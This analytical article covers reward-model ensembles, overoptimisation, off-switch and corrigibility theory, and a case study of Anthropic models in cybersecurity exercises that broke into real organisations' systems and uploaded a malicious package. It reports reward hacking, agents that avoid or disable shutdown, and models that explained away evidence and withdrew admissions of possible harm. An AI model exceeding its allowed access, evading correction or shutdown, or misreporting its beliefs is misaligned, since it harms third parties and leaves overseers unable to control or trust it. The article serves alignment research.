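Best-of-K sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With correct labels, all three combinations (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) finished about 30% above the average single reward model on the gold score. With flipped labels, the improvement was as much as 75%, but the mean overoptimised, so more sampling eventually made the responses worse, which did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

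Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original language model, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the original. Without this KL penalty, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With a β of just 0.01, both methods prevented overoptimisation without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered final performance considerably.

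Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With flipped labels, the variance between them grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the language model was trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model towards responses that some reward models overrated, and the penalty largely stopped this. The disagreement was useful, but the researchers did not compare its size with the size of the errors, so these results do not show that it was calibrated.

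The experiment also can't detect an important kind of error, the biases that reward models pick up from the people who label the data. Flipped labels add noise without favouring any particular style, and the gold model's scores count as true quality by definition. If the gold model scores long lists highly, for example, the experiment treats long lists as good.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretraining ensemble" combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a "fine-tuning ensemble" combined five with the same pretraining seed.

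On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. The next table gives average scores for the top-ranked summary of a Reddit post, using the largest reward models (3 billion parameters).

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds |
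|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a model chose the best of 64 summaries, models with other pretraining seeds scored its choice 0.53 lower than it did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it only 0.25 lower, so comparing scores with them showed less than half as much overstatement. The true overstatement may be larger than 0.53, because all 25 models were trained on the same human judgments.

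The ensembles did improve the results. Each method chose the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared these choices with unselected summaries from the language model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% for the mean of a pretraining ensemble.

The limits were clearer in reinforcement learning. The next table shows how the larger reward model scored an assistant trained with the smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

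| Score used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every version got worse when β fell from 0.05 to 0.025. The pretraining ensemble declined the least, and subtracting the standard deviation made its result worse at both settings. In this test, using more varied reward models helped more than combining them more pessimistically.

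Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that every member of a pretraining ensemble shared. The assistant began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data, among preferred and rejected answers alike. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble's members all rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement gave little protection. The researchers suggest that the members all extrapolated in the same way when responses were far from the training data.

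They did not test calibration directly either, but these failures are strong evidence that it was poor, because the reward models disagreed least on some of their most damaging errors.

### What a shared bias does during training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why shared errors survive. The language model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to

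π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the original model and r(y) is its score. An error of e in the score therefore multiplies the response's weight by exp(e/β).

Suppose the original model deletes the old records in 1% of jobs. Deleting them is truly worth 1 less than leaving them, but the reward models score it 1 higher on average. Training then has the following effect.

| β | Jobs with deletion after training on the true reward | Jobs with deletion after training on the biased average |
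|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.007% | 60% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 99.6% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, training on its mean approaches the result of training on the average of all the reward models the same procedure could produce. Training therefore approaches the ideal result if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, adding members does not remove the bias, and training approaches the figures in the right-hand column.

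The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models, but the constant in the proof can be as high as 5 billion for rewards between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an ensemble of practical size is close to its limit. The theory also assumes perfect optimization. In the paper's experiments, best-of-K sampling came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while three common training algorithms fell well short. None of the experiments used ensembles. The theorem concerns only the mean, so it does not depend on whether disagreement is calibrated.

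### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Another method keeps the mean score and strengthens the KL penalty where the reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the penalty for each response by the variance of its score, σ². The ideal language model then weights responses by π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/(βσ²)). With β at 1, a score of 2 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4 if σ² is 1, but by only 1.6 if σ² is 4.

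Banerjee and colleagues' method keeps responses with uncertain rewards about as common as they were in the original model, whereas a pessimistic score makes them less common. This is sensible if the original model is safe, but if it already deletes records too often, uncertainty about rule F helps preserve that behavior.

A proof for a simpler version of the method shows that weighting by variance never raises the chance of ending up worse than the original model. In an example with three possible responses, the weighting lowered that chance from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that errors average zero, follow a normal distribution, are independent between responses, and have known variances. A shared bias toward lists would violate the assumptions that errors average zero and are independent.

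For each combination of language model and reward source, the researchers trained 80 copies of the model with the variance weighting and 80 without it. The copies trained with the weighting gave more consistent rewards from run to run. In some of these tests, another language model supplied a range of plausible scores for each response, and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range. This definition made the scores unbiased, so these tests can't show whether the method works when the stated uncertainty is wrong.

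*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) studies a more direct discount in gridworlds and simulated robots, without language models. The agent divides each action's estimated value by 1 + u, where u combines disagreement among its own value estimates with disagreement among simulated human annotators. In a grid of 100 squares, three traps gave 4 points per visit although the designer wanted the agent to avoid them. The discount cut trap visits over 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. When Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations, the agent's safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the comparison methods rose steadily.

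The agent may have achieved this mostly by doing very little. Its average reward fell from 166 to 1.2 per episode. Some of that fall was intended, since the traps gave high rewards. But 274 visits at 4 points each add about 11 points per episode, so everything else the agent did must have lowered its reward by about 10. Reaching the goal added 10 points, so this loss suggests that the agent rarely reached it.

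Dividing by uncertainty can also favor uncertain actions when every option has a negative value. If one action has a certain value of −10 and another has an estimated value of −12 with a u of 1, the discount turns −12 into −6 and the agent picks the worse and less certain action. Singha's proofs that the discount penalizes uncertainty apply only to positive values. The method also assumes, without testing it, that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is larger, which would be false for a trap that all the annotators liked.

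### Does conservative training make later training riskier?

Developers often train a language model in stages. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious early stage made later training less safe, the opposite of what might be expected. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with three settings of the coefficient that keeps the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on the mean score of three reward models, and measured true performance by the share of school mathematics problems each version solved.

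The measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward models' score had grown more than true performance, relative to their starting values. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The measure also excludes periods in which true performance had grown more than the score, and those made up most of training. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about −3 million. The measure divides by the model's starting accuracy, so a value that extreme suggests that this accuracy was recorded as zero.

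The experiment doesn't isolate the early stage either, because the KL penalty in the later stage includes the same coefficient. Sahoo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that conservative training makes responses less varied and therefore easier to exploit, but the derivation in their appendix implies that a higher coefficient makes responses more varied. The measured variety was almost the same in all three versions.

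The paper recommends "calibrated" conservatism, meaning a moderate setting of the coefficient. It does not test whether the reward models' disagreement matched their errors. The experiment also provides little evidence about pessimistic decision criteria, because the caution consisted of staying close to a starting model, and the later training maximized a mean.

### Spreading responses across possible rewards

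GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, handle uncertainty about the reward by training the language model to give more varied responses. They sample a reward function in proportion to its credence, sample n responses from the language model, and count only the response that scores best under that function. Over many samples, this rewards the model for giving at least one good response under each plausible reward function.

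Suppose rule 1 has a credence of q and accepts only response A, while rule 2 accepts only response B. If the language model gives response A with probability p and n is 2, the criterion equals

q · [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) · [1 − p²].

This is highest when p = q, so the language model gives each response with a frequency equal to the probability it assigns to that response being right. A larger n makes the frequencies of the responses more even. When q = 95% and n = 3, the language model gives response B 19% of the time.

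This is useful when a person sees several drafts and picks one. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded correct answers to math problems in four length ranges. Ordinary training produced mostly medium-length answers, while the new criterion produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy.

It is a poor fit for the storage agent, which acts only once. With n = 2 and the payoffs from the records case, the agents behave as follows.

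| Agent | Credence in F | Jobs in which it deletes | Average payoff at the warranted credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1% | 91% | 4.1 |
| Calibrated | 5% | 66% | 2.9 |
| Underconfident | 20% | 29% | 1.3 |

Errors in credence have a gradual effect here because there is no switching point. But the calibrated agent earns less than the 4.5 it would get by always deleting, and it takes some risk however large the harm is. If a forbidden deletion caused a harm of 10,000, the agent would still delete in 1.9% of jobs and lose about 9 per job. The criterion is optimistic because it assumes that somebody will discard the worse response before it does harm.

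GX-Chen and colleagues call the resulting diversity calibrated, meaning that it follows the distribution over reward functions they supply. They do not test whether that distribution is correct.

### When pessimism helps

A pessimistic score changes the choice only if the reward models disagree more about some responses than about others. If their scores have the same spread for every response, the minimum lowers all of them by about the same amount and usually leaves the ranking alone. This may explain why the differences between criteria are often small. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean found a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, and both the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty found one to 10.8%, which is a difference of one problem. (The language model was weak, and for most of the problems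 none of the 32 answers was correct, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.)

Pessimism can also reduce quality when the reward models are fairly good. With Eisenstein and colleagues' largest pretraining ensembles, the summary with the highest mean reward out of 64 won 90.0% of comparisons, while the one with the highest minimum reward won 88.3%. With their smallest reward models, which were less accurate, using the minimum was slightly better, at 72.7% against 72.1%.

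A pessimistic score can train a model away from correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges. Each judge gave a score of 1 to answers that matched its own solution and 0 to all others. They ran the experiment with six, three or one of the judges correct.

| Correct judges | Mean score of a correct answer | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
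|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 |

An answer that matches none of the judges scores 0 on all three measures. No answer can satisfy every judge, so the minimum is 0 for every answer and gives the language model nothing to learn from. When three or fewer judges are correct, subtracting the standard deviation ranks a correct answer below one that every judge rejects. The best-of-n criterion did better than both of these scores and ordinary training on the mean. It also did better on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition that were not in the training data.

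Pessimism helps most when reward models make large errors on different responses. Suppose the storage agent uses five reward models like the one in the earlier example, each of which misses a tenth of the destructive plans, and ranks plans by their lowest score. If the misses are independent, only one plan in 10 million is destructive and missed by all five, and the agent could draft about 950,000 plans before its average payoff became negative. If half of each model's misses are common to all five, the rate rises to one plan in 2,000, and the agent could draft only about 190 plans, twice as many as with a single reward model.

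The mean score can be nearly as safe as the minimum if scores reflect the size of the harm. Suppose all five models score harmless plans at 10. Four score a destructive plan at 12, but the fifth detects the harm and scores it at −100. The mean is −10.4, so the agent rejects the plan. But as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, the usual method trains a reward model to predict which response people prefer, not how much the difference matters. If the fifth model scores the plan at 5, the mean is 10.6 and the agent carries it out, while an agent using the minimum would still reject it.

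## Asking people and accepting shutdown

In the records case, the agent can also ask a person before deleting anything, which always scores +8. Deleting has an expected value of 10 − 110q, where q is the agent's credence in F, so an expected-value agent asks when q is above 2/110, or about 1.8%. If it couldn't ask, it would stop deleting only when q reached about 9.1%.

The overconfident agent's credence of 1% is below this threshold, so it deletes the records and loses 3.5 per job compared with asking. The calibrated and underconfident agents both ask, so the underconfident agent does as well as the calibrated one. The other criteria have different thresholds.

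| Criterion | Asks if its credence in F is | Overconfident (1%) | Calibrated (5%) | Underconfident (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | above 1.8% | Delete | Ask | Ask |
| Most likely | above 50% | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 10% | above 10% | Delete | Delete | Ask |
| CVaR, α = 10% | above 0.18% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Entropic, β = 20 | above 0.04% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
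| Worst case or minimax regret | above zero | Ask | Ask | Ask |

An agent that treats the most probable rule as certain has no reason to ask about it. Under the most-likely and chance-constrained criteria, even the calibrated agent therefore deletes the records and loses 3.5 per job.

### When questions become expensive

Underconfidence is harmless in this example only because the agent should ask on every job. Suppose the agent also handles temporary files, for which the warranted credence in F is 0.5%. Deleting them earns 9.45 per job on average. An agent that is as underconfident as before gives F a credence of about 8%, so it asks, and earns 1.45 less per job than it would by deleting the files.

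An agent that asks a needless question loses at most 2, the difference in payoff between asking and a permitted deletion. An agent that fails to ask when it should can lose much more if the harm is large, but needless questions can be far more common. If 990 of 1,000 jobs involve temporary files and ten involve old records, the underconfident agent loses about 1,436 in total and the overconfident one loses 35. With these payoffs, underconfidence causes the larger total loss once there are more than about 2.4 routine jobs for each risky one.

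Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that, before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, asks whether it should shut down. They point out that people judge long plans less reliably than single steps, which is a reason to ask about each step. But the more steps there are, the more the agent loses by asking. If the storage agent asked ten questions per job and lost 2 for each, it would lose 20 to gain at most 10. An agent that weighs these losses will sometimes act without asking.

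### The off-switch game

The standard model of deferral comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, and she knows U but the agent does not. Being off is worth 0. If she lets the agent proceed with probability π(U), the agent's incentive to wait is

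Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A perfectly rational person lets the agent proceed exactly when U is at least zero. The expected value of deferring to her is then the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as both E[U] and 0. So deferring is never worse than acting alone, whatever the agent believes, and it is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

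Overconfidence can still make this incentive to ask very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, booking has an expected value of 10 and asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking has an expected value of 40 and asking 40.5.

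Neth points out that the assistant may also mishear Alice's answer. If it mishears "yes" and "no" equally often, the first assistant should still ask if it mishears less than 31% of answers. The second should ask only if it mishears less than 1.2%.

The gain from deferring depends on how spread out the agent's belief about U is. Suppose that belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so the agent would act if it couldn't ask. In the next table, the error-prone person misjudges U by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so she approves an action worth 1 about 84% of the time and an action worth −1 about 16%.

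| Agent's standard deviation for U | Gain from deferring to a rational person | Gain from deferring to the error-prone person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.126 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.318 |

If asking itself reduces utility by 0.1, the agent should ask a rational person when its standard deviation is above about 1.07. If the agent uses a standard deviation of 0.5 when the evidence warrants 2, it acts without asking and loses 0.296 per decision. If it uses 2 when the evidence warrants 0.5, it asks needlessly and loses 0.096.

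With the error-prone person, the agent that believes 0.5 would act alone even if asking were free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction),

where π′ is the rate at which the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and a correction is a decision that overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. In one of their examples, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch.

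Making the agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated an agent that received a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the reduction was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

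### Any belief and any pattern of mistakes

Normal beliefs are a poor fit for the storage agent, which faces a small chance of a large loss. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases. The agent should act rather than ask if

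P(good) · P(she wrongly stops it) · average gain > P(bad) · P(she rightly stops it) · average loss.

(The printed version of this condition contains a slip, but this form follows from the proof.)

The flat score of +8 for asking leaves out the person's mistakes. Suppose instead that asking itself doesn't lower the score, that she gives the wrong answer with the same probability under either rule, and that the agent does what she says. The inequality then gives the following limits for the overconfident and calibrated agents. The limit for the underconfident agent comes from comparing asking with leaving the records alone.

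| Agent | Asks if the person errs less than | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (1%) | 9% of the time | Deletes |
| Calibrated (5%) | 34% of the time | Deletes |
| Underconfident (20%) | 29% of the time | Leaves |

If the person errs 15% of the time, the overconfident agent deletes without asking and loses 2.8 per job. If the person errs 30% of the time, the underconfident agent also stops asking, leaves the records alone, and loses about 5.2. Both overconfidence and underconfidence can stop an agent from deferring, because an agent tolerates the most human error when its credence is close to the point where it would switch between deleting the records and leaving them alone.

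Wängberg and colleagues take the agent's belief as given, so their theorem shows what an agent should do with its belief but not what happens if the belief is wrong.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the agent learns. The person first sends a message about her preferences, for example which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The agent infers her utility function from the message and decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she sometimes makes mistakes, an agent with no uncertainty about her utility never defers. If messages are costly, such an agent does not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

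Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent 30 noisy preferences. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three agents that used different approximations of the full posterior did defer, and their choices were similar. The researchers conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues' model assumes that both players know the prior from which the person's utility is drawn. An agent with no uncertainty is therefore also correct, although they note that their result would hold for one that was certain and wrong. They consider a shared prior unlikely in real applications and leave open how the results depend on it. They simulate agents with reasonable uncertainty and with none, but not agents whose uncertainty is too small or too large.

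### Reasons not to defer even with accurate beliefs

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an agent has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

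| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent waits only with the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code is worth 1 on average and can do little harm. The agent therefore bypasses her with the older code, even though its beliefs are accurate and she is perfectly rational.

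Garber and colleagues show that an agent can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. Between that case and its opposite, giving the person more information can reduce how often the agent defers under the best policy. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that rarely asks is overconfident.

Caution can also discourage an agent from asking. The argument that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its credences correctly. Neth points out that a risk-averse agent may refuse free information because it gives extra weight to the chance of being misled. An agent may also refuse it if its credences are imprecise or if it gives some probability to its own updating going wrong. Neth considers that doubt about updating reasonable for any physical system.

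CVaR has this effect in the records case. Suppose asking carries no penalty and the person answers wrongly 10% of the time. For the calibrated agent, asking scores 8.05 on average. But there is a 0.5% chance that she wrongly permits a forbidden deletion, which makes the average over the worst tenth of outcomes −5. An agent that maximizes CVaR with α at 10% therefore leaves the records alone, which scores 0.

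### A shutdown command that changes nothing

Deferral can fail completely if the agent gives the true reward function zero probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent tries to maximize a person's reward while learning that reward from her behaviour.

In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and advises the agent. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the agent calculates 2 + 52θ. It is correctly unsure about θ, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it regardless of her advice.

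The person loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1. She earns at most 2 in any other case, so her average payoff is negative whatever she advises. Letting her order a shutdown before the harm occurs does not help, because her order can only shift the agent's credence from one value of θ to the other, and the faulty agent prefers to continue under both.

Directly programming the agent to obey shutdown orders raises the average payoff to 0.9. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one, so she gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one. But if the faulty agent can take a route on which nobody can shut it down, it will. Carey considers compensating the agent for the reward it loses by shutting down. This works if avoiding the shutdown button would leave the agent slightly worse off, but not if it would leave the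 agent slightly better off.

Testing the agent's model against the person's behaviour can miss such faults. Under one proposal, the agent obeys for a trial period and may stop obeying afterwards only if its model has predicted the person's choices accurately. Carey imagines an agent that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Its prediction appears correct whenever the person takes the good action, but after the trial the agent takes the bad action every time.

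The theorem about rational people does not rule out these failures, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. In a comment on his post with Freedman, Adam Gleave replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that CIRL's developers never claimed it would work despite such errors. He prefers an agent that asks only when it is unsure, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. But he agrees that an agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may dismiss her request for chocolate as a mistake.

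Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard for behaviour that does not refer to the agent's beliefs. The agent must shut down when told to, ensure that the person is in a position to order a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and ensure that shutting down would do no net harm. They prove that the person's expected payoff is then at least as high as a neutral baseline. However, the standard requires a person to supervise the agent constantly, even when it is working well.

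*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference strictly above the task, so that no expected gain on the task can outweigh it. In the file-deletion game, such an agent would wait with both kinds of code and earn 1 instead of 1.75. Errors in its beliefs about the task would no longer affect whether it waits, but it would also wait when it had good evidence that waiting is pointless.

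### Uncertainty that a person can resolve

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it knew its reward function was the average of the candidates. If the storage agent has 5% credence in F and thinks nobody knows the company's rule, it deletes the records just as it would if deletion were certain to earn 4.5.

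An agent's reason to ask people or accept shutdown depends on how much it expects to learn. One measure of this is *expected information gain*, the average KL divergence of the agent's later credences from its present ones. This is zero if the agent expects no observation to change its credences, however uncertain the agent is. It can also be high when the agent doesn't need the person, because the agent has another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

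Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, raise a related objection, which they call the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about colours but not about whether they want paperclips.

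If an agent has learned what people want, it may be harmless for it to stop deferring to them. Stopping while it is still wrong is dangerous, and this can happen when its posterior becomes too narrow. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists two conditions for deference, which are well-founded uncertainty about the objective and a correct model of humans as its source.

Asking is useful only if the answer could change the agent's choice, even when the information gain is positive. Suppose the calibrated storage agent consults someone who is right 60% of the time, and she says that deletion is forbidden. The agent's credence in F rises from 5% to 7.3%, which is still below the 9.1% at which it would stop, so it deletes the records anyway.

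An overconfident agent needs much stronger evidence to change its decision. If the person is right 85% of the time, her "no" should raise the agent's credence in F from 5% to 23%, so it should leave the records. The overconfident agent starts at 1%, so her "no" raises its credence to only 5.4%, and it deletes the records. It updates correctly on her answer, but its starting credence is too low for her to stop it.

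### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a similar update makes some worries about shutdown less persuasive. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley implies, under certain assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of continuing to run. Thorstad replies that this describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, so the agent should consider a catastrophe more likely, and many agents would then prefer to shut down. He adds that an agent that cares about people's preferences has a reason to comply that does not depend on the outcome.

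The argument holds up well against ordinary overconfidence when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose people are 100 times as likely to request a shutdown if continuing would be catastrophic. An agent that gave catastrophe a probability of one in a million would raise it to about one in 10,000 after a request. It would then stop if the harm were more than about 10,000 times its gain from continuing, which is presumably the case when human survival is at stake. The same update would not change the storage agent's decision, because its possible harm of 100 is only 10 times its gain of 10.

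If the agent's credence in a catastrophe is zero, the request does not change it. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to ignore such requests must defend the assumption that the agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's example shows that one reversed sign can produce confusion this severe. Carey calls errors of this general kind realistic but doesn't estimate how often they would occur in a finished system.

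## Language-model agents that misjudge which rules are in force

A language-model agent does not normally keep a list of candidate rules with a probability for each. Researchers have to infer which rules it believes are in force from its actions, its answers to questions, and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. All three can mislead, because the written reasoning can be incomplete, the answers depend on how a question is worded, and an agent that misjudges how likely a rule is to apply can make the same choices as one that misjudges the stakes.

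Suppose the storage agent deletes protected records. It may have mistaken the company's live storage for a test copy, misread an instruction to clear old files as covering these records, or known that deletion was forbidden and gone ahead anyway. Only the first two are errors in its credences, the first about its situation and the second about the rules. Better evidence about the storage should prevent the deletion in the first case, and a clearer statement of the rule should prevent it in the second, but neither would necessarily stop an agent that disregards the rule. Researchers can therefore learn something about the cause by editing what the agent has seen and running it again.

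### Security tests that reached real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) applies this method to incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

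Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

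In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security firms that check new packages. Anthropic showed each output the model had received during the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

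A second model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with the 31% that the model judged to be real in its own reasoning.

This resembles overconfidence because the models' stated beliefs moved much less than the evidence warranted. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 5% that a system is real, then makes three independent observations, each three times as likely on a real system as in a simulation. Its credence should rise to 59%. If it explains away each observation as a realistic detail of the simulation, its credence stays at 5%. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same observations as the internet, so no observation could count against it. An agent can avoid this problem only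 by starting with a low credence in such an elaborate replica.

Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, so training may have made the models too ready to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. That assumption would usually be correct during training, and presumably in most security exercises. An agent that always assumed its surroundings were simulated could therefore be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in every case where real companies were at risk.

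### Beliefs that follow actions

Some of the evidence suggests that Mythos 5's stated beliefs depended on what it was already doing. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might do so. That share fell to around 15% about 180 actions later, and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

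At one point, Mythos 5 gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. An agent maximizing expected value with a credence of 5% should continue only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the gain. At 1%, it could accept a harm of up to 99 times the gain. Across all the cases in which the model admitted some possibility of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked the same follow-up question, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

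Anthropic then edited the run to make the systems look more realistic. With these edits, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real, measured just before it committed to its plan, rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, such a large change in the stated belief should have changed the behaviour.

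When a line stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model may have had a very high threshold for stopping, disregarded the harm, or stated beliefs that did not match whatever was guiding its actions. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unstated doubt, but it considers those results inconclusive.

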